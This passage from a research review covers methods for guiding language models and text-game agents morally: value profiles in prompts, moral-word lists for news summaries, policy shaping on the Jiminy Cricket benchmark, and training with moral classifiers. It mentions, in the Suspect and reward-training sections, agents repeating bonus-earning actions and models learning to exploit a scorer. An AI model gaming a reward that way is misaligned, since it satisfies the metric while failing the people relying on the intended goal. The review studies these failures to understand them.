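To widen the range, Russo and colleagues put value profiles into the prompt.

1. A language model extracted the values from the comments and the models' explanations. The team grouped the resulting 3,783 expressions into 60 values, such as honesty, harmony and freedom.
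2. The team counted how often people invoked each value across all dilemmas. This gave a general distribution G₀.
3. For each topic t, they fitted a distribution Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀), which starts from the general one and can depart from it. A larger α keeps it closer, and they used α = 10.
4. For each answer, the program drew a profile from the topic's distribution, such as its three most prominent values with weights, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile.

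Repeated draws gave different profiles, which produced a range of answers. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most disputed dilemmas. Some of this improvement probably occurred because the profiles came from comments on the same dilemmas. But the gap also fell from 24 points to 11 on 300 new dilemmas, so most of the benefit carried over.

The team also built profiles from the eMFD, the general lexicon based on highlighted news articles, by scoring the words in the comments on each dilemma. These profiles brought no improvement. The benefit of the 60 domain values also disappeared when the team merged them into six moral foundations, so how fine the categories are may matter more than where they come from. A general list of 60 values would be a useful further test.

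Another possible explanation is that any varied set of prompts spreads out a model's answers and brings them closer to a split vote. The persona results count against this, because giving the model a different age and gender for each answer also varied the prompt but did not beat the better models without personas. Using profiles with randomly chosen values would test this more directly.

A person asking for advice usually sees one answer, so a distribution over dozens of answers is of little use to them. Russo and colleagues therefore merged several profiles into a single explanation and had 100 people compare it with an ordinary one. Readers preferred the merged version in 51.6% of the comparisons and found it more pluralistic but about equally clear and useful. A smaller gap between the model and its target also does not mean better advice, because the target is the opinion of one English-speaking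 forum.

### Preserving the moral words of a news article

The closest controlled test of writing guided by moral words is Liscio and colleagues' study of news summaries. The researchers wanted the summaries to be faithful to the articles, so the right moral words were those the journalist used or quoted. They set aside 60 articles for testing from a collection of 400, in which annotators had marked every event and labelled about a fifth of the events as morally charged. They then compared five prompts for summarizing each article in at most 200 words, using Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

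1. The plain prompt asked for a summary.
2. The direct prompt asked for one "preserving the moral framing that the author gave to it".
3. The self-listing prompt added that the model should first list the morally framed words and then keep as many as possible.
4. The classifier prompt supplied a list of such words found by a smaller model, which the team had trained on the other 340 articles.
5. The annotator prompt supplied the words that people had marked in that article. This is impractical for daily use but shows what a more accurate list could achieve.

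The trained classifier found the annotated words with an F1 of 0.47, while the summarizers reached only 0.22 to 0.24 when they listed the words themselves. Llama's summaries scored best on automatic quality measures, so the human evaluation used those. Sixty-two crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in the articles, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved each passage. Eight media and communication researchers gave overall ratings for 24 of the articles.

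| Prompt | Annotated words kept, of about 19 | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Direct | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Self-listing | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Classifier's list | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Annotators' list | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The direct prompt is a fairer baseline for measuring the list's effect than the plain prompt, because it included the same request for the moral framing as the classifier prompt and the same system message describing the model as a moral expert. Compared with the direct prompt, the list raised the crowd rating from 3.22 to 3.40 (p = 0.006) and the expert rating from 3.46 to 3.96 (p = 0.094). The headline gain in the crowd rating, from 3.15 to 3.40, is measured against the plain prompt, which lacked both the request and the description, so it can't be attributed to the list alone.

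That is a modest effect, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong. With ten possible pairs of prompts, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require p below 0.005, and no difference in the crowd ratings reaches that threshold. The summaries written from the classifier's list were also longer than those from the direct prompt (174 words against 161), which gave them room to preserve more. But length did not correlate with the ratings within any method, so it probably explains little of the gain.

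The experts rated summaries from all four prompts that mentioned moral framing above those from the plain prompt, and the differences among those four were not significant. Just asking for the framing produced more than half of the total improvement in the experts' ratings, but almost none in the crowd's. The experts judged each summary as a whole and the crowd judged separate passages, so the two groups may have noticed different things.

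### More moral words, no better ratings

Summaries written with the annotators' list kept the most moral words, but neither group of readers rated them higher than summaries written with the classifier's list. Across articles, the number of moral words a summary kept did not correlate with its crowd rating (correlations for the five prompts ranged from −0.19 to 0.03). Someone choosing between the two lists by word count would have picked the annotators' list, even though readers rated its summaries slightly lower.

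Liscio and colleagues suspect that a long list spreads the model's attention too thinly. The annotators' median list had 21.5 words, compared with 16.5 for the classifier's. The annotators' list gave the worst summaries of all when a crowd worker had highlighted one to three passages, and the best when the worker had highlighted four to six. This pattern fits this explanation, but the groups are small.

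There is also some evidence in favour of keeping the words. Highlighted passages received average ratings of 3.5 to 3.8, above the overall averages, when the summary kept one of their annotated words. This is expected, because a summary is most likely to keep a word from a passage when it covers that passage.

The experts explained their ratings by comparing pairs of summaries, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories. Loss of moral framing accounted for 58% of the comments on the plain summaries and 2% of those on the summaries made with the classifier's list. Experts also valued quotations. The articles contained 4.3 quoted passages on average, the summaries made with the classifier's list 3.4, and the plain summaries 1.2. A word list may therefore help partly by leading the model to quote people, which also makes clear whose judgement the reader is getting. But the quoting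 can go wrong. In one self-listing summary, the model put "regrettable" and "negative" in separate quotation marks, having picked both from a longer statement by protesters.

A more serious fault was that some summaries added moral framing absent from the article. One added that some revelations were "a blow for the Trump campaign". Complaints about such additions made up 23% of the comments on the self-listing summaries, 17% for the annotators' list, 14% for the direct prompt and under 3% for the other two. The first three percentages correspond to about eleven, six and seven comments, so the ranking of the prompts is uncertain. Liscio and colleagues conclude that models may project their own moral biases onto neutral passages when they lack proper guidance. The result for the annotators' list doesn't fit this explanation well, since that list gave the most accurate guidance and its summaries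 still drew such complaints. The risk of added moral framing is consistent with what Greco and colleagues found when they asked models to emphasize moral content.

Each list contained only words from the article the model was about to summarize, so none was a domain lexicon. A lexicon for climate reporting would also contain words that a given article never uses, and a prompt to include them would encourage the additions that the experts disliked. A program could first remove the entries that do not occur in the article, but the study did not test this. It also did not test a list of neutral words from the same article, which would show whether the words need to be moral or whether any list of the author's words helps.

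Marking the moral words inside the article, or stating which sentence each came from, gave worse results than simply listing them. Replacing the words with their dictionary forms changed little.

### Political side effects

Prompting a model with a moral value can also change what it writes about politics. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave each of 12 models answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected one value, and presented the answers as the model's own. The models then took the Political Compass Test, which asks how far respondents agree with 62 propositions and places them on two axes from −10 to 10. Higher scores are further right on the economic axis and more authoritarian on the social axis. The table shows the average difference in score between endorsing a value and rejecting it. For the last two columns, the models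 were asked to choose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with that moral profile.

| Value | Economic, own view | Social, own view | Economic, appeal to voter | Social, appeal to voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −7.4 | −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −8.4 | −5.6 |
| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| Purity | 0.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |

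Care and fairness moved the models towards the economic left and social liberty, and the other three foundations moved them mainly towards social authority. A single line telling the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected a foundation shifted its answers in the same directions, so the effect does not depend on the questionnaire.

These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary prompt, because they compare endorsement with outright rejection. A developer who adds "write with compassion" to a prompt moves the model from its default, which may already be close to endorsing care. The test also requires the model to agree or disagree, and it doesn't measure free text.

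Yuan and colleagues compared the models with people for two ethical theories but not for the five foundations. Human participants who favoured utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total benefit, stood 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points closer to authoritarianism than those who rejected it. For the models, the differences were 2.4 and 2.0, so they seem to have exaggerated the link between utilitarianism and right-wing economic views.

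This may not matter for a leaflet about missed appointments. But if the clinic uses the same prompt in a chatbot that also answers questions about who should pay for treatment, it should compare those answers with and without the moral instruction.

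## Guiding an agent that acts through text

An agent that acts through text needs a moral check at every step, because each line it writes changes its situation and a prompt sets a standard only once, before the model writes anything. In a text adventure game, for example, the player types a command such as "open door" or "take coat", and the program describes what happens. The aim is acceptable conduct, so the check has to assess what each command does. Researchers have mostly tried policy shaping, which subtracts a moral penalty from the estimated value of each possible action before the agent chooses one.

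### Twenty-five annotated games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard test, Jiminy Cricket, which is built from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading 400,000 lines of source code. They marked each line where something morally significant happens and recorded whether it is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1.

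A mark means only that an action has a bad aspect, which something else might outweigh. For example, stealing a gun to prevent a murder would still count as theft.

The games' points are a poor guide to moral behavior. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert playthroughs were immoral. One scene awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another awards none for helping an old man.

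### Subtracting a penalty from an action's value

The agent in the original experiments took each turn as follows.

1. The game prints a description of the scene.
2. CALM, a version of GPT-2 trained on transcripts of people playing such games, proposes a short list of commands. Without it the choice would be unmanageable, since the game *Zork I* allows about 10¹⁴ commands per turn.
3. A second network estimates a value Q for each proposed command, which is the total of future points the agent can expect after it, with later points counting for less.
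4. A moral scorer rates each command, and the program lowers the Q of those it rates as immoral.
5. The agent draws a command at random, using the same exponential formula that turns a language model's logits into probabilities.
6. The game responds. If the agent earned r points, training moves the old estimate of Q towards r + d × (the highest Q in the new scene), where d is slightly below 1.

The penalty in step 4 followed a threshold rule:

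Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the scene, a is the command and f(a) is its immorality score. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which makes a flagged command about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely relative to the others. Their scorer was a RoBERTa classifier trained on everyday moral cases. It read the command as a sentence, such as "I take coat.", and was only 63.4% accurate on a hard set of moral questions.

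Each agent played every game from five starting points, because agents that always started at the beginning got stuck before reaching most of the marked scenes. Immorality in the table is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others in one episode of up to 100 commands.

| Agent | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty proportional to the classifier's score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
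| Penalty taken from the game's points | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Threshold rule with the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Threshold rule with the human annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert playthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The threshold rule reduced immorality by 39% while barely reducing the agent's progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, apparently because it divides the difference by the smaller of the two immorality scores. With the human annotations in place of the classifier, the same rule reduced immorality by 96%, so the rule worked well and the classifier was the weak point.

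The threshold also helped, because a proportional penalty lowers the value of nearly every command, including harmless ones that the classifier rates as slightly immoral, and this noise slowed the agent down. Reward shaping, which subtracts the penalty from the game's points, was less effective, but it has the advantage of applying the penalty after the action, when the consequences are known.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since no agent completed more than 4% of the games on average. An agent may show low immorality only because it never reached the difficult scenes. The expert did more harm in total than the agent with the threshold rule, but less per percentage point of progress (0.14 compared with 0.52).

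### Training the action generator on social norms

A system can also stop harmful commands from appearing on the list in the first place. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, did this with Delphi, the moral scorer from the story experiment. Delphi is too large to run on every command in a long game, so they used it once, to weight the examples from which a small GPT-2 learned to propose commands. For each recorded command a in scene c, the training error was

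L = λ × (1 − P(bad | c, a)) × L_seq

L_seq is the usual error in predicting the recorded player's command, P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad, and λ is a constant. If Delphi assigns a command a 90% probability of being bad, that command counts one tenth as much as a harmless one, so the generator rarely learns to propose it. Once trained, the agent plays without Delphi or a penalty on Q.

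Before testing this agent, called GALAD, Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked the benchmark's annotations by showing crowd workers 210 marked scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant and agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time. Their answers matched the full label, which includes who is affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. The team therefore ignored severity and counted only whether an act was good or bad, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

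GALAD completed 3.76% of the games and scored 1.26 for harmfulness, 15% lower than the least harmful earlier agent, which used the threshold rule and scored 1.48. When the team gave that earlier agent GALAD's extra training transcripts, it completed 3.62% of the games, the best earlier result, but its harmfulness rose to 2.16. The 25% reduction in harm that the paper reports is a reduction in harm per unit of progress.

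With policy shaping added, GALAD's harmfulness rose slightly to 1.33 and its completion fell to 3.54%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that it is easier to teach an agent in advance what not to do than to make it balance points against penalties during play. This may be right, but GALAD also had a better scorer than the agents with the threshold rule. The experiment included no agent that used Delphi only for policy shaping, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scorer and how much from the change in method.

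The team also trained a version with the weighting reversed, so that it favoured commands Delphi rated as immoral. Its harmfulness was 2.2 and its completion rate was 3.49%, lower than GALAD's. Behaving badly did not help the agent progress, at least in the early parts of the games that these agents reached.

### MoralStrength in a murder mystery

All these scorers rate morality on a single scale from good to bad. In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tried to replace this scale with the five moral foundations. Their supervisors included Enrico Liscio and Pradeep Murukannaiah, who also worked on the study of news summaries.

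The students first tried a BERT classifier trained on tweets, which recognized almost nothing in the games. They then tried MoralStrength, the crowd-rated lexicon, but it missed so much that they annotated one game by hand for their experiments. They chose *Suspect*, in which a reporter at a Halloween party must solve a murder, because it involves all five foundations and is set in a recognizable world. For each of the game's marked events, the group agreed on five scores from −3 (strong vice) to 3 (strong virtue).

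In *NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text*, De Leeuw (2023) converted MoralStrength's ratings to the same scale as these annotations and compared the two. The first two columns of numbers show the share of marked events that express each foundation, and the last two show the sum of all scores.

| Foundation | Events, annotators | Events, MoralStrength | Sum, annotators | Sum, MoralStrength |
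|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 62.4% | 22.2% | −99 | −77 |
| Fairness | 28.2% | 0.8% | −35 | −1 |
| Loyalty | 12.0% | 0.8% | −15 | −2 |
| Authority | 48.7% | 1.7% | −80 | 1 |
| Purity | 35.1% | 6.8% | −57 | 19 |
| Any foundation | 100% | 31.6% | | |

The lexicon detected moral content in 31.6% of the events, mostly harm. It found almost nothing for fairness, loyalty and authority. Its total for purity has the wrong sign, so an agent guided by the lexicon would on balance receive a bonus where the annotators saw degradation.

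It also judged severity poorly. It scored about 26 events (22.2%) for care, and their scores total −77, so nearly all of them must have received the most severe score, −3. For example, it gave "You try to attack / kill the dog" −3, while the annotators gave it −2 because the victim is an animal.

De Leeuw traced individual errors to the lexicon's entries. "You slap someone" and "You try to pet the dog" received no score because neither "slap" nor "pet" is in the lexicon. "You tip the bartender" scored 3 for purity, but the annotators had marked it as mild care and fairness. Washing one's hands also scored 3 for purity, which is high for such a minor act. An attempt to break into a car with a crowbar counted as harm because its description contains "destruction", although the annotators saw cheating and subversion.

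In a companion thesis, *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, Șerbănescu (2023) reports that "I pick up shield" received a high care score because the lexicon does not distinguish the noun "shield" from the verb. In another, *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) notes that "Killing is bad" counts as immoral.

The annotations are also imperfect. The five annotators were computer science students from western Europe, and they often disagreed before settling on a joint score. They gave the player credit for using the toilet and a penalty for trying to take a chandelier that hangs out of reach. But debatable judgments like these can't explain why the lexicon missed a slap.

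### Commands contain few moral words

Even 31.6% overstates how useful the lexicon would be to an agent. De Leeuw's examples are the benchmark annotators' descriptions of events, which often name the offence, as in "Attempted destruction of property". An agent has to judge a command before acting on it, and commands give much less detail. Timmerman (2023), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, ran MoralStrength on the commands in the expert playthroughs. It detected 10 (2.2%) of the 465 commands that the benchmark marks as morally significant. When Boudier (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, connected MoralStrength to an agent playing the games, it rated every action the agent took as morally neutral.

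Timmerman gives two reasons. First, the games use ordinary words for immoral acts. "Take" followed by an object is theft if the object belongs to someone else, but the word alone doesn't reveal this. Second, some commands are immoral only because of their consequences. "Light candles with match" looks harmless, but in one game it blows up the room and kills the player.

A larger lexicon would solve only part of this problem. "Slap" and "pet" are easy to add, but listing "take" as a vice would penalize an agent for picking up a clue or a key, which players of these games do all the time. An entry for a whole phrase, such as "take corpse", would work better, but someone would have to think of every such phrase. Recognizing that the candles will cause an explosion requires information about the room, which a lexicon doesn't contain.

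The same difficulty would affect current agents that operate computers. A command that deletes a clinic's patient records may consist of a technical abbreviation and a file name, with no word from any moral lexicon.

### Contradictory results in play

De Leeuw also let agents play *Suspect*, one guided by MoralStrength and one by the annotations. All the Delft students used a formula that adds a weighted moral score to Q:

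Q′ = Q + w × Σ wᵢqᵢ

Here qᵢ is the action's score for foundation i (positive for virtue and negative for vice), wᵢ is that foundation's importance, and w is the overall weight of morality.

At w = 10, the agent with MoralStrength behaved more morally than the agent with the annotations and made as much progress. At w = 43, it behaved less morally and made less progress throughout. De Leeuw suspected that an unknown factor in the learning part of the system had influenced the results, and considered this part of the study inconclusive.

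Chance is enough to explain the agent's apparent success at w = 10. If MoralStrength scored nearly every command as neutral, as it did for Boudier, it hardly guided the agent, and changing the weight would have made little difference. The success would then not be evidence for or against the lexicon.

De Leeuw proposed expanding MoralStrength into a lexicon for games and comparing the two. This would have directly tested whether a domain-specific lexicon improves an agent's conduct. None of the companion theses ran the comparison, and the next Delft thesis on these games used a language model as the scorer.

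### What extreme weights do

The companion theses used the hand annotations to study how much weight to give morality. Boudier searched for the best weight with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them at random. Immorality fell as the weight rose and levelled off near zero once the weight reached about 45, while progress showed no pattern. The search settled on a weight of about 93 to 95. Șerbănescu used the same kind of search and reports an optimum of 4.

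The scores for theft show why immorality levels off. The students scored many thefts as −2 for fairness and −2 for authority. Timmerman divided the scores by 3 so that they ran from −1 to 1, and the usual importance of each foundation was 0.2. The moral score of such a theft is then 0.2 × (−2/3) + 0.2 × (−2/3), or −0.27. With w = 1, this reduces the odds of the agent choosing the theft over a neutral command by 23%. With w = 10 it reduces them by 93%, and with w = 45 the theft practically never happens. If Boudier used the same scaling, every weight above 45 had nearly the same effect, and little besides random differences in progress would have led the search to favor 95 over 50.

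The students disagree about whether a huge weight prevents progress. Lubbers used a weight of 100,000 and found that most agents with extreme settings repeated the same actions without making progress. An agent that ignored morality reached 7% completion, and agents with a weight of 10 reached at most 3%. Șerbănescu's agent with a very large weight took no immoral actions and reached 1.81%, slightly ahead of the 1.34% of the supposedly optimal agent, though Șerbănescu acknowledges that this may have been a lucky run. Both students found that agents that considered only morality made no progress, so an agent also needs some incentive to advance.

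Timmerman applied the moral score to one foundation at a time, with w = 1, and compared sampling, where the agent is more likely to choose commands with a higher value, with strict choice, where it always takes the command with the highest value.

| Foundations that count | Immorality, sampling | Completed, sampling | Immorality, strict | Completed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 2.88% | 2.91 | 1.62% |
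| All five | 4.41 | 1.42% | 0.26 | 0% |
| Care | 5.27 | 1.53% | 1.38 | 2.77% |
| Fairness | 5.15 | 1.01% | 0.80 | 0.52% |
| Loyalty | 5.98 | 1.92% | 5.52 | 2.41% |
| Authority | 3.80 | 1.01% | 0.66 | 0.19% |
| Purity | 5.25 | 1.84% | 4.32 | 5.18% |

With all five foundations and strict choice, the agent did almost no harm but made no progress. Timmerman concludes that *Suspect* requires some immoral acts, although the agent may just have got stuck.

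Such scores can be misleading. In the logs, the strict agent that considered only loyalty typed "enter phone" 60 times in places. Each attempt made the player bump their head, which the benchmark counts as harm but loyalty doesn't cover. The strict agent that considered only care danced with another guest over and over, because the annotators had scored dancing as care. This kept its immorality score low, though it did almost nothing good. When virtue earns a bonus, the system repeats whatever earns it most easily, as it did in word choice, where a strong bonus for care words produced "the clinic loved". Timmerman suggests making the agent choose another command after a certain number of repetitions.

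Each row in the table comes from a single run per method, and changing how the unshaped agent chose its commands was enough to halve its immorality. All the studies relied on GPT-2 to propose commands, many of which the games didn't understand. A current language model would very likely propose better ones, but an agent using it would also get further into the games and reach more scenes where progress requires harm. Moral shaping may therefore hinder stronger agents more than it did the agents in early studies.

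### A theft that protects someone

The most recent work from Delft is a master's thesis. Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, had Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, label the benchmark's marked events by foundation. Each event gets a 1 for every virtue or vice it involves and a 0 for the rest, with no degrees of severity. The value of an action then becomes

Q′ = Q − γ × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

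where the sum runs over the five foundations, γ is 10 as in the original experiments, and the weights wᵢ form a moral profile. Sagar took the profiles from average questionnaire scores of American liberals, moderates and conservatives, scaled to add up to one.

| Foundation | Weight for liberals | Weight for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.262 | 0.195 |
| Fairness | 0.273 | 0.198 |
| Loyalty | 0.173 | 0.202 |
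| Authority | 0.174 | 0.215 |
| Sanctity | 0.118 | 0.190 |

Suppose an agent can steal a pistol from a guest who is about to shoot someone. Let the theft have a Q of 1.2, and let the only alternative, leaving the room, have a Q of 1.0 and no moral labels. If the labels record both the protection (care) and the theft (cheating), the liberal penalty is

10 × [0.262 × (0 − 1) + 0.273 × (1 − 0)] = 0.11

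and the conservative penalty is 10 × (−0.195 + 0.198) = 0.03. The good and bad aspects almost cancel out. The next table shows what happens if the language model labels the same act differently.

| Labels for the theft | Liberal penalty | Liberal Q′ | Conservative penalty | Conservative Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 2.73 | −1.53 | 1.98 | −0.78 |
| Care, cheating | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
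| Care, cheating, subversion | 1.85 | −0.65 | 2.18 | −0.98 |

Both profiles favour the theft over leaving the room if the labels are care and cheating, and both oppose it otherwise. The labels therefore matter much more than the profile's politics. Unlike the original threshold rule, the formula can represent a conflict between values, but only if the scorer detects both values. The formula also treats saving a life and a small kindness alike, because both score 1 for care.

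The formula would also work with labels from a lexicon. With labels from MoralStrength, tipping the bartender would count as sanctity and raise Q by 1.18 under the liberal profile and 1.90 under the conservative one.

### Results of the Patronus agents

Sagar trained agents on five of the games. The main agent used a weight of 0.2 for every foundation. The vice figures are the average amount of labelled vice per percentage point of the game completed.

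| Agent | Game completed | Vice, five games | Vice, without *Enchanter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral shaping | 6.55% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Original threshold rule | 5.00% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Patronus, equal weights | 6.29% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Patronus reduced vice by about two thirds with little loss of progress. Its virtue score also rose, from 0.01 to 0.07, but most of this gain came from labelling mistakes in the fantasy game *Enchanter*. When the player tries to enter a dangerous area, the game prints a warning, for example that there could be quicksand ahead. The language model labelled these warnings as care, so the agent got credit for walking towards danger. Without *Enchanter*, virtue was close to zero for every agent. The thesis's claim that Patronus does more good than harm overall therefore has little support.

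Sagar checked 150 of the labels, fully agreed with 70.7% and found 19.3% completely wrong. The language model had labelled everything three times with very similar results, but this shows only that it was consistent, since it repeatedly made the same mistake about the warnings.

The reduction in vice is more credible, but the comparison with the threshold rule is uneven. The older agent's classifier used only the command, whereas Patronus looked up labels based on the benchmark's annotations, which describe what each action leads to and would not be available outside the benchmark. Sagar also measured vice with the same labels that had shaped the agent's choices, so an offence that the language model overlooked was neither penalised nor counted. A fairer comparison would have included the threshold rule with the human annotations, which had nearly eliminated immorality in the original experiments,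 but Sagar did not test it.

The political profiles had small effects. Agents accumulated 0.79 units of harm with the liberal profile, 0.83 with the moderate one and 0.88 with the conservative one, which matches the order of their care weights. For cheating, the liberal and conservative agents tied at 0.16 and the moderate one had 0.14, which doesn't match the fairness weights. Sagar attributes this mismatch to chance in how the agents explored, and the differences in harm may also be due to chance.

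The games also offer a conservative profile few chances to produce distinctively conservative conduct, because almost nothing in them involves loyalty or sanctity. Harm makes up 63.5% of all the labels in the five games, loyalty and betrayal together make up 2.4%, and the virtue of sanctity appears once in 767 labels.

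## Changing the model by training or by steering its internal states

Prompts and policy shaping leave the generator's parameters unchanged, so their effect ends when someone removes the instruction or the penalty. Training changes the parameters, so it affects everything the model writes afterward. Steering alters the model's internal states during generation without changing its parameters. It requires a model whose parameters can be downloaded, whereas training is also possible on some closed models because the companies that own them sell fine-tuning.

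### From a moral score to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several texts, a scorer gives each text y a reward r(y), and a program adjusts the model's parameters θ:

Δθ ∝ (r(y) − b) × ∇ ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. Suppose four drafts of a clinic's leaflet receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first two drafts become more probable and the other two less. The update weights the best draft twice as heavily as the second best, because its reward is 0.4 above the average rather than 0.2. All the words in a draft share its reward, so the update also raises the probability of words that had nothing to do with the score.

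Training of this kind can ruin a model's prose if strange sentences happen to score well. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model π₀:

R(y) = r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

If training has made a draft 20 times as probable as it was originally, a β of 0.1 costs it 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30. A draft with a reward of 0.9 then counts for only 0.60, less than a draft with a reward of 0.7 whose probability hasn't changed. Training that fully maximized the penalized reward would end at

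π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

This applies the reweighting from the example of the found wallet to complete texts. With β = 0.5, the probability of a draft with a reward of 1, relative to that of a draft with a reward of 0, is multiplied by about 7. With β = 0.1, it is multiplied by about 22,000. The penalty keeps the text close to what the original model would have written, but it doesn't depend on whether a high score is deserved, so the model may still learn to exploit the scorer.

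### Fewer norm violations in generated stories

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of a moral classifier as a training signal in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*. They wanted GPT-2 to write fewer descriptions of behaviour that breaks social norms. They started with a classifier that two of them had helped build from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. They adapted it to science fiction summaries and to a catalogue of fictional plots. It transferred poorly to short stories about everyday life, so they collected new labels for those stories and trained a separate classifier.

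For each collection, a small GPT-2 first learned to imitate the stories. It then continued sentences from them, and the classifier gave each continuation s a verdict C(s), 1 for acceptable and 0 for not. The training error was

L(s) = ℓ(s) × [1 + ρk(1 − C(s))]

where ℓ(s) is the average error in predicting the words, ρ sets the strength of the punishment, and k shrinks by 0.05 with each round. If ρk is 2, an unacceptable sentence counts three times as much as an acceptable one. The formula contains no comparison with the original model. Peng and colleagues relied on the ordinary word error to keep the sentences coherent, and trained only one of the model's 12 attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other). Their description leaves one step unclear. A larger error makes a bad sentence less probable only if the program treats some other words as the correct ones, and they do not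 specify which words those are.

The table shows the percentage of continuations that broke norms, according to the classifier and to crowd workers.

| Stories | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 64 | 26 | 58 | 23 |
| Catalogue of plots | 81 | 59 | 73 | 53 |
| Science fiction | 35 | 16 | 27 | 18 |

People also judged the text improved in all three cases. For science fiction, the relative fall was 55% when measured by the classifier but only 31% when judged by people, so the classifier, which also supplied the reward, overstated the gain. The first two rows are based on only 50 sentences each. Fluency, measured by how predictable the text was, hardly changed.

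The classifier judged each sentence without its context, which is a serious limitation in fiction. In one sentence labelled as breaking norms, a character slaps a door and locks it, which could happen in a kidnapping or a rescue. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that heroes often have to do bad things for good ends. They also compared the norm labels of 600 sentences with their tone and found that the two conflicted in 47% of cases, so rewarding cheerful text would train something quite different from good conduct.

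### Rewards from outcomes and rewards from classifiers

A developer can avoid scoring language if a program can count the situation's outcomes. Tennant and colleagues (2025) did this for language model agents that play simple games against other players. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they designed several reward functions, some based on utilitarianism and some on deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than results.

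Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points. If only one does, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4. A utilitarian reward could be the sum of both payoffs, which is 6 when both cooperate and 4 when only one does. A deontological reward could ignore the payoffs and subtract 3 points whenever the agent fails to cooperate with a partner who has just cooperated. Both rewards depend only on the agent's moves, not on its wording.

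The trained agents applied the same moral standard in other games. *MoralReason* criticizes this evidence because the new games resembled the training games and the rewards covered only the agents' choices, not their reasoning. The larger difficulty for a developer who wants better leaflets or stories is that these texts have no payoffs to add up.

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, each trained to follow a different moral value. The reward was the probability, according to a classifier, that a reply conformed to that value. A further step combined the five replies to suit a given moral profile. The researchers evaluated each copy on 5,000 new questions using the same probability they had used as its reward, so the results don't show whether a reader would notice more care or fairness in the replies.

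### Diagnosing a reply before rewriting it

A developer can train a model on written explanations of what is wrong with a text instead of rewarding a score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, trained small models to examine a reply and then revise it. Their example of a moral error is a suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home. A model that checks only for offensive words will miss this suggestion because it contains none.

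For remarks of this kind, the model learns to work in five steps:

1. Name the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Describe their consequences.
3. Explain which moral foundations the consequences involve.
4. Judge whether the reply respects or violates those foundations.
5. Decide which actions to change, and write a new reply.

A shorter procedure for openly offensive text only finds the offensive words and removes them. The training material for the five steps came from a corpus of 23,600 prompts and replies. People had already marked the moral foundations, given a verdict and supplied a better reply. A language model received these answers and wrote the explanations that connect them. The explanations therefore justify a known result, and some may be wrong even where the result is right.

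On toxic text, the short procedure lowered the average toxicity score of the revised replies to between 0.03 and 0.04. Only prompting the same models to revise the replies left it between 0.14 and 0.32. Training on the same data without explanations gave the highest scores, 0.42 to 0.49, which suggests that the explanations helped. In a blind test on 300 items, people preferred the short procedure's revisions 64% of the time over those of a model trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

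The results on social bias are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues write that the five-step method performed best, but in their table the short procedure has the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons. The two columns may have been swapped. High accuracy is also easy to achieve, because a revision counts as correct if it chooses the unbiased option. That option is usually that there isn't enough information to answer, so a model that always gave that answer would score very well.

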